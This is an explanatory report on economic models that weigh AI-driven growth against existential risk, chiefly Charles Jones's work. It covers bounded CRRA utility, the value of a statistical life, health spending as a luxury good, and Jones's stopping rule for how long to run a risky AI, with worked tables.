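# Bounded utility and the trade-off between growth and existential risk in economic models of AI

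## How economists put consumption, life and the risk of death on one scale

Economists use models of AI and existential risk to work out what chance of human extinction is worth accepting for much faster growth in living standards. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave this question a simple mathematical form in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). He supposed that AI could raise growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the average US rate over the past 150 years, at some risk of killing everyone. The extinction risk he found worth accepting ranged from one in three down to a few percent or zero, depending heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), but the numbers below come from the 2023 working paper.

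Weighing a higher income against a shorter life requires a common unit. Economists developed one long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly to study health spending and safety rules.

### Utility and its curvature

Utility, written u(c), measures how good a year of life is for a person. In these models it depends only on c, the person's consumption that year. More consumption is always better, but each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Economists call the gain from one more unit of consumption marginal utility, written u′(c).

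In the standard formula, marginal utility is c^(−γ), where c is consumption. The exponent γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. These proportions are the same for rich and poor, so the formula is called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA.

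Risk is in the name because the same exponent also describes a person's attitude to gambles. Suppose a coin toss would permanently double a person's consumption on heads and halve it on tails. With γ = 1, the person is indifferent to the toss. With γ = 2, the person refuses it, and would still refuse if heads multiplied consumption by a thousand or any other finite number (own arithmetic).

Adding up marginal utility from the first dollar to the last gives utility itself, apart from a constant ū ("u-bar"):

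u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)  when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c  when γ = 1

When γ = 1, utility rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so every tenfold increase in consumption adds about 2.3 to utility, whether the person starts poor or already has a thousand times today's income. Utility is therefore unbounded, as it is when γ is below 1.

When γ is above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Dividing by 1−γ, which is also negative, turns the whole term into a deduction from ū. With γ = 2, the formula is u(c) = ū − 1/c. As the deduction shrinks, utility rises towards ū without ever reaching it, so utility is bounded. Even a singularity, which in these models means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite, could not raise the utility of a year of life above ū.

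### Why death counts as zero

In most of economics, the constant ū doesn't affect choices. If someone is choosing between a car and a holiday, adding the same constant to the utility of each doesn't change which one they prefer. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why choices about survival are different, a point they credit to the economist Sherwin Rosen. Lifetime utility is roughly utility per year multiplied by the number of years lived. Raising ū adds utility to every year, which makes extra years more attractive relative to extra goods, so the level of utility matters as well as its slope.

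Economists conventionally give death a utility of zero. Jones calls this a free normalization, since any other number would work as well. A life worth living must then have positive utility, but without a constant, the CRRA formula gives negative utility at every level of consumption whenever γ exceeds 1. With γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c. This implies that everyone, however rich, would be better off dead, and that living longer would make them worse off. Adding a large enough constant ū fixes this. Hall and Jones remark that many earlier studies of longevity left the constant out, and so had to restrict γ to values between zero and one.

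When γ exceeds 1, the constant ū therefore sets both how much better an ordinary life is than death and the upper bound on utility. Its value cannot be inferred from financial behaviour, as the economist Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. People's saving and investment choices reveal the curvature of utility, but two investors with the same γ and very different values of ū would hold identical portfolios. Only choices that put life itself at risk provide information about the level of utility.

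### What a year of life is worth

Workers often trade money against the risk of death when they choose jobs. Suppose workers in a dangerous job earn $1,000 a year more than they would in an otherwise similar safe one, and the job adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly chance of dying. Ten thousand of these workers together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price of any particular person's life.

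To turn the VSL into a statement about utility, economists work out what one more year of life is worth to the person living it. The year brings u(c) units of utility. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts those units into dollars. Dividing again by c expresses the result in years of the person's own consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

If utility were proportional to consumption, v would equal 1 and a year of life would be worth what the person spends in it. Diminishing marginal utility pushes v above 1. The denominator values all of the year's consumption at the low marginal utility of the last dollar, while the numerator is the total utility of that consumption, including basic food and shelter, which are worth far more than they cost. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) interpret v as the percentage rise in consumption that a person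 would need in return for a life 1 percent shorter.

Under the CRRA formula u′(c)·c is just c^(1−γ), so the division gives

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)  when γ is not 1

v(c) = ū + log c  when γ = 1

Jones takes a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, which gives a ratio of 6.25. He rounds this to 6, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. He measures consumption in multiples of today's American average, so that c = 1 today, and chooses ū for each γ so that v(1) = 6. That makes ū equal to 6 when γ = 1, and to 6 + 1/(γ−1) when γ is larger.

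Jones's inputs for the figure of six were both low for 2023, but the errors nearly cancelled. For 2024, the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $13.7 million, and FRED's *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures* gives private consumption of $58,499 per person. With the VSL spread over 40 years, the ratio is 5.9 (own arithmetic). Adhami and colleagues, including Jones, got 4.87 for 2006, using a VSL of $7.4 million spread over the same 40 years and consumption of $38,000 per person, which included government services.

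Raising consumption without raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) lowers the value of life measured in years of consumption. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) raised annual consumption to $56,000 but kept the VSL at $10 million, which makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that is only 4.5 years of consumption per year of life (own arithmetic). Jones was still using $10 million in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A value between 4.5 and 6 seems a fair reading of the American evidence, though the VSL is uncertain enough that Adhami and colleagues test their results at half and at one and a half times their baseline.

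### How much riches can add

Once ū is set, the formula gives the utility of a year of life at any income. The table shows this utility at multiples of today's consumption, with death at zero (own calculation from Jones's formula and calibration).

| γ | Today | 10 times | 100 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 10.6 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 6 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.99 | 7 |
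| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 6.49995 | 6.5 |

Every row starts at 6 because marginal utility equals 1 at today's consumption, which makes u and v equal there. With γ = 2, no increase in consumption, however large, can add more than one unit to the 6 that a year of life is already worth, and a tenfold increase adds 0.9.

Suppose a person who would lose six units of utility by dying can accept a one-time chance p of immediate death in exchange for a permanent rise in consumption. The gamble breaks even when (1−p) times the new utility equals 6. The next table shows the factor by which consumption would have to rise to make up for a given risk (own calculation). It ignores the growth that people would enjoy anyway, which Jones's second AI model includes.

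| γ | 1% risk of death | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.95 | 403 |
| 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.99 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 3 | no amount |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.65 | no amount | no amount |

The first column hardly varies because, at a risk of 1 percent, the required raise depends almost entirely on the VSL. People who disagree about γ would ask for the same 6 or 7 percent. Their answers diverge as the risk grows. At 10 percent, a person with γ = 1 would accept the risk for a doubling of consumption, while no increase would be enough for a person with γ = 3. The VSL alone therefore cannot settle the question about AI, because multiplying it by the risk works only for small risks. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones does this for a 1 percent chance of one death and gets $100,000, already more than a year's GDP per person,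 which is about $86,000. Weighing a one-in-four chance of death against unprecedented wealth requires the whole utility curve, and the part that matters lies far beyond any income for which there are data.

Jones writes in his summary that the tolerable risk depends critically on whether utility is bounded, but his leading cases, γ = 1 against γ = 2 and 3, differ in curvature as well as in whether utility has a ceiling. The tables help separate the two effects, because the row for γ = 1.1 differs from log utility almost only in having a ceiling. That ceiling is 16, and a person would need ten billion times today's consumption to get within one unit of it, so for tenfold or hundredfold gains the row looks much like the log row. With γ = 1.1, infinite consumption would justify a risk of up to 62.5 percent, against 14 percent with γ = 2 and 8 percent with γ = 3. A ceiling therefore leads to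 caution only if it is slightly above today's level of utility.

Boundedness decides only whether some prize could justify *every* risk short of certain death. Infinite consumption could do so under log utility, but no prize could if utility has a ceiling, however high. Within the CRRA family, the gap between today's utility and the ceiling is 1/(γ−1), so the height of the ceiling and the curvature are a single choice, which is why the two are so often not distinguished. Other formulas could separate them, for instance with utility that curves sharply over ordinary incomes and then keeps rising slowly. The evidence on γ, and on whether one formula also fits very rich societies, therefore has to address more than whether γ is above 1.

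With γ = 2, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption also depends on v, the value of life at the starting point. It equals 1/(1+v), which is 14 percent when v is 6 and 18 percent when v is 4.5. People in poorer countries have a lower v. Adhami and colleagues, using log utility, estimate just under 2 for Ethiopia in 2019 and an average of 2.7 across 101 countries. At 2.7 the same formula gives 27 percent (own arithmetic). Jones argues more generally that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. This is a little at odds with calibrating to the average American, since extinction would affect everyone.

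The calibration breaks down at low levels of consumption. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3 it reaches zero at roughly $11,000 (own arithmetic). The formula implies that life below these levels is worse than death, which hardly anyone living on so little would accept. With log utility the threshold is only about $100 a year, which largely avoids the problem. Jones's models start from the American average and move upwards, so the flaw does not affect their calculations, but it is a reason to treat the formula as a local approximation.

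### From one person to everyone

Extinction is a matter for a whole society, and the models hand the decision to a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to maximise expected total welfare. Welfare is the sum, over all future moments, of the number of people alive multiplied by the utility of each, with later moments counting for less:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

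N(t) is the population at time t, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight on future welfare falls. At 2 percent, a year of life 50 years from now counts 37 percent as much as the same year today; at 1 percent it counts 61 percent. A constant population with constant utility forever is worth 1/ρ times one year's welfare, which is 50 years' worth at 2 percent and 100 at 1 percent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, gives 2 to 4 percent as roughly the range that the US and British governments apply, and less than 1 percent as a rate that longtermists, who give great weight to distant generations, might choose. A lower rate increases both the loss from extinction and the gain from lasting riches, so its effect on the trade-off isn't obvious. If consumption rises immediately and then stays constant, both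 the loss and the gain are multiplied by 1/ρ, so the discount rate cancels out of the comparison.

Adding up people in this way is a moral position called total utilitarianism. Adhami and colleagues use the same sum to measure growth, but do not claim that it is better than a standard based on welfare per person. Its main consequence for the AI models is that the planner treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. This equivalence lets economists use wage premiums for dangerous jobs to inform a decision about human extinction. Jones concedes that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, and that taking this feeling into account could lower the acceptable risk.

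Risk enters the models in two forms, so a figure such as "1 percent" is ambiguous unless the form is stated. An annual extinction risk, written δ (delta), applies in every year that society uses the technology, and the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). An annual risk of 1 percent adds up to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction over ten years and 39 percent over fifty, and if society never stops using the technology, extinction is eventually certain. Jones's first AI model uses an annual risk, and society chooses how many years to run the technology. With a one-time risk, humanity either dies when it adopts AI or is safe from it afterwards. Jones's second AI model uses this form to find a risk cutoff, written δ*, which is the largest one-time chance of extinction at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare. His 2025 paper on safety spending also uses a one-time risk, set at 1 percent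 in the baseline and occurring after about a decade. Spread evenly over those ten years, that is an annual risk of about 0.1 percent.

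## Hall and Jones (2007) and Jones (2016): why richer societies buy more safety

Jones's AI models build on two earlier papers that are not about AI. In 2007 Hall and Jones asked how much a country should spend on medicine. In *Life and Growth*, Jones asked how growth theory changes once new technologies can save lives or end them. He had in mind technological dangers in general, such as pollution, nuclear accidents, global warming and bioengineered viruses. Jones dates the first draft to 2008 in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2016. The figures below come from the April 2013 version (Jones 2013).

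The argument in both papers depends on v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If v rises as people get richer, they will want to spend a growing share of their income on staying alive, which makes safety a luxury good.

### Health spending as a luxury

Health care rose from 5.2 percent of Americans' total spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. Hall and Jones looked for the cause of the rising share in people's preferences. They thought the explanation many health economists give, new and expensive treatments, was incomplete. People don't have to use a treatment just because it exists, and someone must have thought it worth inventing. The health share had also risen in virtually every advanced country, under very different insurance systems.

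Their simplest model has one representative person with income y, who spends c on ordinary goods and h on health. Health spending buys a longer life, so life expectancy is x = f(h) and lifetime utility, leaving discounting aside, is x·u(c). Moving a dollar from c to h makes every year slightly poorer and adds a little time at the end. With η (eta) for the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1 percent more health spending, the best split satisfies

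h/c = η × v(c)

As income grows, v(c) rises, which raises the health share. A third car adds little utility to a year in which someone already has two, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. How much v rises depends on γ. Starting from v = 6, doubling consumption raises v to 13 if γ = 2 but only to 6.7 if γ = 1 (own arithmetic). But η may fall as medicine runs out of easy gains. If no treatment could carry anyone past the age of 100, extra money would eventually buy no extra life and the health share would stop rising. Hall and Jones describe a race between the two effects, and theory alone cannot determine which is stronger.

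The argument does not need bounded utility. Any bounded utility function will eventually make v rise, but v also rises under log utility.

Hall and Jones split the population into twenty age groups and computed the health spending on each that a social planner would choose between 1950 and 2050, with income per person growing at 2.31 percent a year. To do this, they first had to estimate how health spending affects survival, which is probably the weakest step. They assumed that better technology and higher spending together explain two thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide, and that factors such as education, cleaner air and less smoking explain the rest. On that assumption, 10 percent more health inputs raise health status (the inverse of the death rate) by 2.5 to 4 percent among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.4 percent among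 the oldest.

With γ = 2, their baseline, the optimal health share rises steeply, and in most of their runs it passes 30 percent by 2050. Across all runs, the 2050 share ranges from 23 to 45 percent. The low figure comes from setting γ = 1.01, which makes the optimal share decline gradually because v rises too slowly to offset the diminishing returns to medicine. A rising health share therefore requires a γ clearly above 1, and how far above depends on the medical estimates.

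The assumed VSL mainly affects the level of the best share. Hall and Jones used $3 million, near the bottom of a published range of roughly $2 million to $9 million, and got a best share for 2000 close to the actual one. With $5 million, it would have been 28 percent, almost double what Americans spent. The close fit in the baseline is weak evidence for the model because it depends on choosing a low value. The extra spending also adds little to life expectancy, which reaches only about 81.5 years in 2050, below the 85.5 that the historical trend would give. Hall and Jones suspect that they assumed returns that diminish too quickly.

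Hall and Jones acknowledge some evidence contrary to their prediction, which is that individuals with higher incomes within the United States do not spend proportionally more on health. They answer that insurance limits people's choices and may hide the effect of income. This is plausible, but it leaves the prediction untested at the individual level.

A more direct test is whether the value of life rises faster than income. Two studies that Hall and Jones cite, by Costa and Kahn and by Hammitt, Liu and Liu, found it rising about twice as fast, in line with γ = 2. But Jones reports that Viscusi and Aldy's survey of many VSL studies found it rising more slowly than income. If that finding held, v would fall as people got richer, and the mechanism would lower the share of income spent on safety instead of raising it.

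The LessWrong post *the rising premium of life part 2* accepts that a model of this type fits the spending data but finds it a poor match for how people behave towards non-economic risks. It also notes a feedback that could separately raise spending on safety, because cutting the yearly risk of death by a given percentage adds more years of life when that risk is already low. Hall and Jones's full model has a version of this feedback, since a fall in mortality at later ages raises the value of saving someone now.

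### Growth as Russian roulette

The economist William Nordhaus used to ask friends whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. Jones credits part of his interest in the subject to this question. Over the century, American life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77, and average income rose about sevenfold. Nordhaus judged the two gains about equally valuable, but standard growth theory dealt only with income.

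Jones's first model in *Life and Growth* is deliberately bare. One person lives in each period. She inherits a stock of knowledge that gives her consumption c, and she has a single decision to make, whether to do research or to stop. Research succeeds with probability 1−π and raises her consumption by a proportion ḡ. With a small probability π it ends in a disaster that kills her, and her utility is zero. If she stops, she keeps c and runs no risk. Her expected utilities are

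Research: (1−π) · u(c(1+ḡ))

Stop: u(c)

When ḡ is small, a successful idea adds about u′(c)·ḡc to her utility, the extra consumption times its marginal value. Research is then worth the risk if (1−π)·u′(c)·ḡc is larger than π·u(c), the chance of disaster times the utility she would lose. Dividing through by u′(c)·c gives

ḡ > π/(1−π) × v(c)

In this model, ḡ and π are constant and only v(c) changes, so the long-run outcome depends on whether life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as generations get richer.

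If γ is below 1, life is worth living without the constant ū, and Jones sets it to zero. Then v is fixed at 1/(1−γ), and a gamble worth taking for the first generation is worth taking for every later one. With γ = 0.5, v is 2, and a 2 percent rise in consumption justifies any risk below about 1 percent, at any level of wealth (own arithmetic). Growth continues forever, interrupted only by occasional disasters.

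If γ is above 1, v rises without limit as consumption grows. Early generations are poor, so they accept the risk of doing research. Once consumption reaches a level Jones calls c*, another 2 percent of growth is no longer worth even a tiny chance of death, and research ends for good.

Research also eventually stops under log utility (γ = 1). This is more surprising, because with log utility a large enough gain could justify any risk short of certain death. But no single idea in this model offers a large gain. Each success adds the same amount of utility, log(1+ḡ), while the utility at stake keeps growing, so the gamble gets steadily worse.

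The table applies Jones's exact condition to ideas that each raise consumption by 2 percent and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. It starts from today's American consumption with v = 6 (own calculation).

| γ | Consumption at which research stops, as a multiple of today's | Ideas tried by then | Chance of at least one disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never stops | no limit | eventually certain |
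| 1 | about 970,000 | about 700 | 50% |
| 1.1 | about 500 | about 310 | 27% |
| 1.5 | 7.3 | 101 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 55 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 29 | 3% |

In Jones's model, growth eventually stops for every γ of 1 or more, but when it stops depends heavily on γ. With γ = 2, a society stops growing when it is three times as rich as Americans are now, while with γ = 1 it continues until it is nearly a million times as rich and has an even chance of a disaster before it gets there.

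A disaster in this model kills the generation then alive, but another replaces it in the next period, so humanity does not go extinct. The decision-maker gives no weight to later generations, who would inherit the knowledge.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that the risk in this set-up also comes from each experiment rather than from the passage of time. Speeding up research would make the same experiments happen sooner without changing the total chance of disaster. A society in this model can lower that chance only by never running some of the experiments.

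### When research can also save lives

The roulette model leaves out the research that makes people safer, such as vaccines, airbags and autopilots. Jones's fuller model includes this research but drops the disasters, so no idea harms anyone. Scientists look for ideas that either raise consumption or save lives, and workers use those ideas to make either ordinary goods or life-saving ones. A person's yearly death rate is h^(−β), where h is now the quantity of life-saving goods per person. Raising h by one percent cuts the death rate by about β percent.

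Jones gives both sectors the same production functions, so that neither has a technological head start. If society kept fixed shares of its scientists and workers in each sector, both would grow at the same rate ḡ (here the economy's feasible long-run growth rate) and the death rate would fall towards zero. The best allocation usually looks quite different. It sets

(workers in life-saving) / (workers in consumption) = β × death rate × value of a life relative to consumption

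As the economy grows, fewer deaths are left to prevent, but each life becomes more valuable if γ is above 1. If the consumption and life-saving sectors grow at the same pace, the death rate falls at a rate proportional to β, and the value of life relative to consumption rises at a rate proportional to γ−1. Workers move into the life-saving sector if γ−1 is larger than β, and into the consumption sector if β is larger.

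When γ is greater than 1+β, the value of life wins. The shares of scientists and workers in the consumption sector shrink towards zero, consumption ideas arrive more slowly, and in the long run consumption grows at

ḡ × [1 + β(1+k)] / [1 + (γ−1)(1+k)]

where k is the ratio of feasible growth in income per person to population growth. With β = 0.25, γ = 2 and k = 1, the fraction is one half. An economy that could raise consumption by 2 percent a year would choose 1 percent. A higher γ slows consumption further but never stops it.

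When γ is less than 1+β, consumption instead grows at the full rate ḡ, and the life-saving sector's share of scientists and workers shrinks, though the death rate still falls. The two sectors grow at the same rate only if γ exactly equals 1+β. In all three cases, growth in GDP per person, which counts both kinds of goods, tends towards ḡ, so a shift towards safety slows consumption growth but not long-run GDP growth.

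The two models give different results for log utility (γ = 1). Growth ends in the roulette model, but in the fuller model γ = 1 is always below the threshold and consumption growth does not slow. The fuller model gives the same result for γ = 1.2 if β is 0.25, even though utility is then bounded above. Jones attributes the difference to how people die. In the roulette model deaths depend on how fast the economy grows, so full safety means no growth, whereas in the fuller model they depend on the *level* of life-saving technology, which can rise alongside consumption. He says economists have little information for choosing between such specifications.

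When the paper came out, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016), offered readers a choice between very long-lived people with a static standard of living and people who die at eighty but whose living standards double every generation. At the optimum in the fuller model, people live ever longer and still get richer, but more slowly than they could.

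### What research spending suggests

To judge which side of the threshold the real economy is on, Jones first estimates β. Age-adjusted American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007, while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. The ratio of the two, 0.29, is probably too high an estimate of β because it attributes the whole decline to health spending. The age-by-age estimates in Hall and Jones are 0.10 to 0.25 for people between 20 and 80. The threshold for γ is then about 1.3 at most. Many estimates of γ are higher, though Jones cites two studies that point to a γ below 1.

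If γ is above the threshold, research should be shifting towards saving lives, and it has been. Health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, the share rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and pharmaceuticals made up around 4 percent of US patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999.

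Consumption data show the same pattern. Between 1950 and 2009, American health consumption per person grew by 4.67 percent a year and other consumption by 1.84 percent, when both are deflated by the same price index. With the official price index for health, which Jones thinks misses improvements in quality, health consumption grew by 3.1 percent a year.

This evidence fits the case in which safety slows consumption, but it doesn't show that the model explains why. Insurance or public programmes may have raised health spending for reasons outside the model, and health research would then have grown in response, a possibility Jones acknowledges. The model also describes a planner's best choice, whereas the data come from economies with Medicare, patents and considerable waste. Health is also only a rough proxy for life-saving, since it includes cosmetic surgery and excludes fences around swimming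 pools. Jones presents the evidence as a reason to take the case seriously but says it is not decisive.

For γ of 1.5 or 2 and β of 0.10 or 0.25, Jones finds that long-run consumption growth would be 33 to 79 percent of the feasible rate, with an average of 56 percent. He also simulates a path from a starting point resembling the United States, where consumption growth eventually falls to 1.3 percent a year, although 3.2 percent is feasible. He uses γ = 2.7 and β = 0.6 for this simulation to match a few facts about the US economy, but this β is about twice his own empirical estimate. He calls the exercise an illustration, which seems right.

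The same reasoning had already appeared in environmental economics, where, as Jones notes, Stokey (1998) and Brock and Taylor (2005) found a similar drag on growth from pollution when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place *Life and Growth* in that line of work and observe that none of these papers solves for the best path of risk over time, or determines when a society that follows it has any chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. They build their own model to do both. The question of permanent survival hardly applies to the roulette model, because a new generation always appears after a disaster.

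## Jones's first AI model: how many years to run a risky technology

In the roulette model in *Life and Growth*, each generation can accept a small risk for a small gain. In his 2023 paper on AI, Jones makes the gain much larger and the disaster worse. The technology raises growth to 10 percent a year while it runs, but if it goes wrong it kills everyone, leaving no new generation to carry on. Society can switch it on and later off, and chooses only how many years to run it.

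### The stopping rule

Suppose society runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g over that time, from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT). With an annual extinction risk of δ, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones then treats the whole risk and the whole gain as arriving at once, on the day of the decision, and survivors consume the higher amount forever, with no further growth. T is therefore more a measure of how intensively society uses the AI than a number of calendar years, according to the notes on Jones's lecture for Markus' Academy, an online series from Princeton.

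Expected welfare is the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

EU = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

As before, N is the population and ρ the discount rate.

One more year of use lowers the chance of survival by a proportion δ, which costs each person δ·u(c) in expected utility. It also raises consumption by g·c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c). Another year is worth it as long as

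g · u′(c)·c > δ · u(c)

Dividing both sides by u′(c)·c leaves g on the left and δ·v(c) on the right. The planner should stop at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ

The planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the annual existential risk. This is almost the same condition as in the roulette model. Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio, and it equals 10 when g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. An American today values a year of life at about six years of consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing every future year is as bad as a permanent 6 percent cut in consumption. Another year of AI permanently raises consumption by 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. But growth makes life more valuable, and the planner switches the AI off once the same 1 percent chance is as bad as a permanent 10 percent cut.

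Population N and the discount rate ρ do not appear in the rule because N/ρ multiplies the expected loss and the expected gain alike. Doubling the population doubles both the number of people who might die and the number who might get rich. A longtermist and a government economist who use different discount rates but the same γ would run the AI for the same number of years. This result depends on Jones's assumption that growth arrives immediately, and it fails if growth takes years to arrive.

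### Forty years or four and a half

With γ = 2, Jones's calibration sets ū to 7, so v(c) = 7c − 1, which is 6 at today's consumption of 1.

- The rule requires 7c* − 1 = 10, so c* = 11/7 = 1.571.
- Consumption grows at 10 percent a year, so e^(0.1T) = 1.571 and T = 0.452/0.1 = 4.52 years.
- The chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 4.52) = 0.044.

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c. Ten years of growth at 10 percent add one unit to log c, and v must rise by four units before the planner stops, so the planner runs the AI for forty years.

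The next table gives Jones's results for a δ of 1 percent, plus two columns calculated for this report. Expected utility is 6 if the planner never uses the AI. The last column shows how long the AI could run before society would have been better off never starting it.

| γ | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Best number of years | Chance of extinction | Expected utility | Longest use that beats none |
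|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 6.70 | 95 years |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 6.08 | 10 years |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 6.04 | 5 years |

A 55-fold rise would take average American consumption from $40,000 a year to about $2.2 million. For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the least developed countries. With γ = 2, the planner stops when consumption reaches about $63,000.

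When γ is 2 or 3, the best plan gives an expected utility only about 1 percent higher than leaving the AI off. Running the AI for too long can reduce expected utility by much more than that. If γ is really 2 and society runs the AI for the forty years that suit γ = 1, expected utility falls from 6 to 4.7. If γ is really 1 and society stops after four and a half years, expected utility is 6.2, still slightly higher than today (own arithmetic).

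Uncertainty about γ therefore favours shorter use of the AI. A planner who thought γ = 1 and γ = 2 equally likely, and averaged the two utilities, would run it for about ten years at a risk of nearly 10 percent (own calculation), well short of the midpoint between 4.5 and 40 years. Averaging different utility functions is open to dispute, but these two have the same utility and marginal utility at today's consumption, so they at least share a unit.

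### When the risk doubles

Jones says his values for δ, 1 and 2 percent a year, are "completely made up". He chose them because they give very different answers.

At an annual risk of 2 percent, the benefit-cost ratio falls to 5. A year of life in America is already worth 6 times annual consumption, so the first year of AI would bring an expected loss of 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, and the planner never starts it. Jones sets this value, v, to 6 at today's consumption for every γ, so the planner declines whether utility is log or has γ = 3. Curvature matters only after the AI starts, when it controls how fast v rises.

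The planner uses the technology only if δ is below 1.67 percent a year, the threshold at which δ × 6 equals 10 percent. If v is 4.5, the low end of the plausible American range, the threshold rises to 2.2 percent and the planner accepts the 2 percent risk that Jones's planner rejects. Log utility then gives five years of use and a 9.5 percent risk, and γ = 2 gives about ten months and a 1.7 percent risk (own arithmetic). The VSL could easily be off by that much, so the refusal at 2 percent is less secure than it looks.

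Jones compares only two values of δ. The next table covers a wider range, giving the best number of years to run the technology, then the total chance of extinction. These are my own calculations from Jones's rule, with g at 10 percent and v at 6.

| Annual risk δ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
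| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 11 months, 1.4% | 6 months, 0.7% |
| 2% | never | never | never |

With log utility, a safer technology leads to a higher total chance of extinction, because the planner runs it for longer. As the annual risk δ shrinks towards zero, the total risk the planner chooses approaches 63 percent. The 940 years of 10 percent growth should not be taken literally, but the pattern explains why the log case seems so reckless. Society would still gain from the safer technology, since expected utility rises as δ falls.

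Whatever δ is, the total risk never rises above about 5.4 percent with γ = 2, and never above 2.9 percent with γ = 3. The planner runs a safer AI for longer, but soon stops because each further year adds so little utility. The made-up δ is less of a problem for these cases than Jones's remark suggests, since it greatly changes the number of years but moves the total risk by only a few percentage points. Lowering v to 4.5 raises the maximum for γ = 2 only to about 7 percent (own calculation).

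These limits also hold for any growth rate, because c* and the total risk depend only on the ratio g/δ. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that a world where AI raises growth a lot may also be the world where the existential risk is real. If g and δ both tripled, the planner would stop at the same consumption and accept the same total risk, but in a third of the time.

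In slides from August 2025, Jones cites a survey of experts whose median estimate of the risk from AI was 5 percent. That figure is a total, so it cannot simply replace δ, which is the risk per year of use. But it is close to the highest total risk that the rule ever allows when γ is 2.

### Why rich and poor disagree

The value of life rises with consumption, so the optimal number of years to run the AI depends on a person's income. Everyone with γ = 2 would like to stop when their consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. Poorer people start further below that level, so they would run the AI for longer, and they gain more from each year of use.

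A society with a quarter of American consumption, about $10,000 a person, would run the AI for 18.4 years if γ = 2, g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent. Its consumption would rise from 0.25 to 1.571 times the current American level, a factor of 6.29, and the chance of extinction would be 1 − e^(−0.184), or about 17 percent (own arithmetic). Americans with the same preferences would accept a 4 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent, Americans would not run the AI at all, while the poorer society would run it for about 12 years and accept a 22 percent risk.

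The formula exaggerates this difference somewhat. At a quarter of American consumption, it values a year of life at 0.75 years of consumption, but Jones cites Sherwin Rosen's point that v should not be below 1. A person who loses a year of life also loses that year's consumption, so the year is worth at least that much to her. A better starting value is the international average of 2.7 that Adhami and colleagues found with log utility. With this value and γ = 2, the result is 11 years and a risk of about 10 percent (own arithmetic), still more than twice what the American planner accepts.

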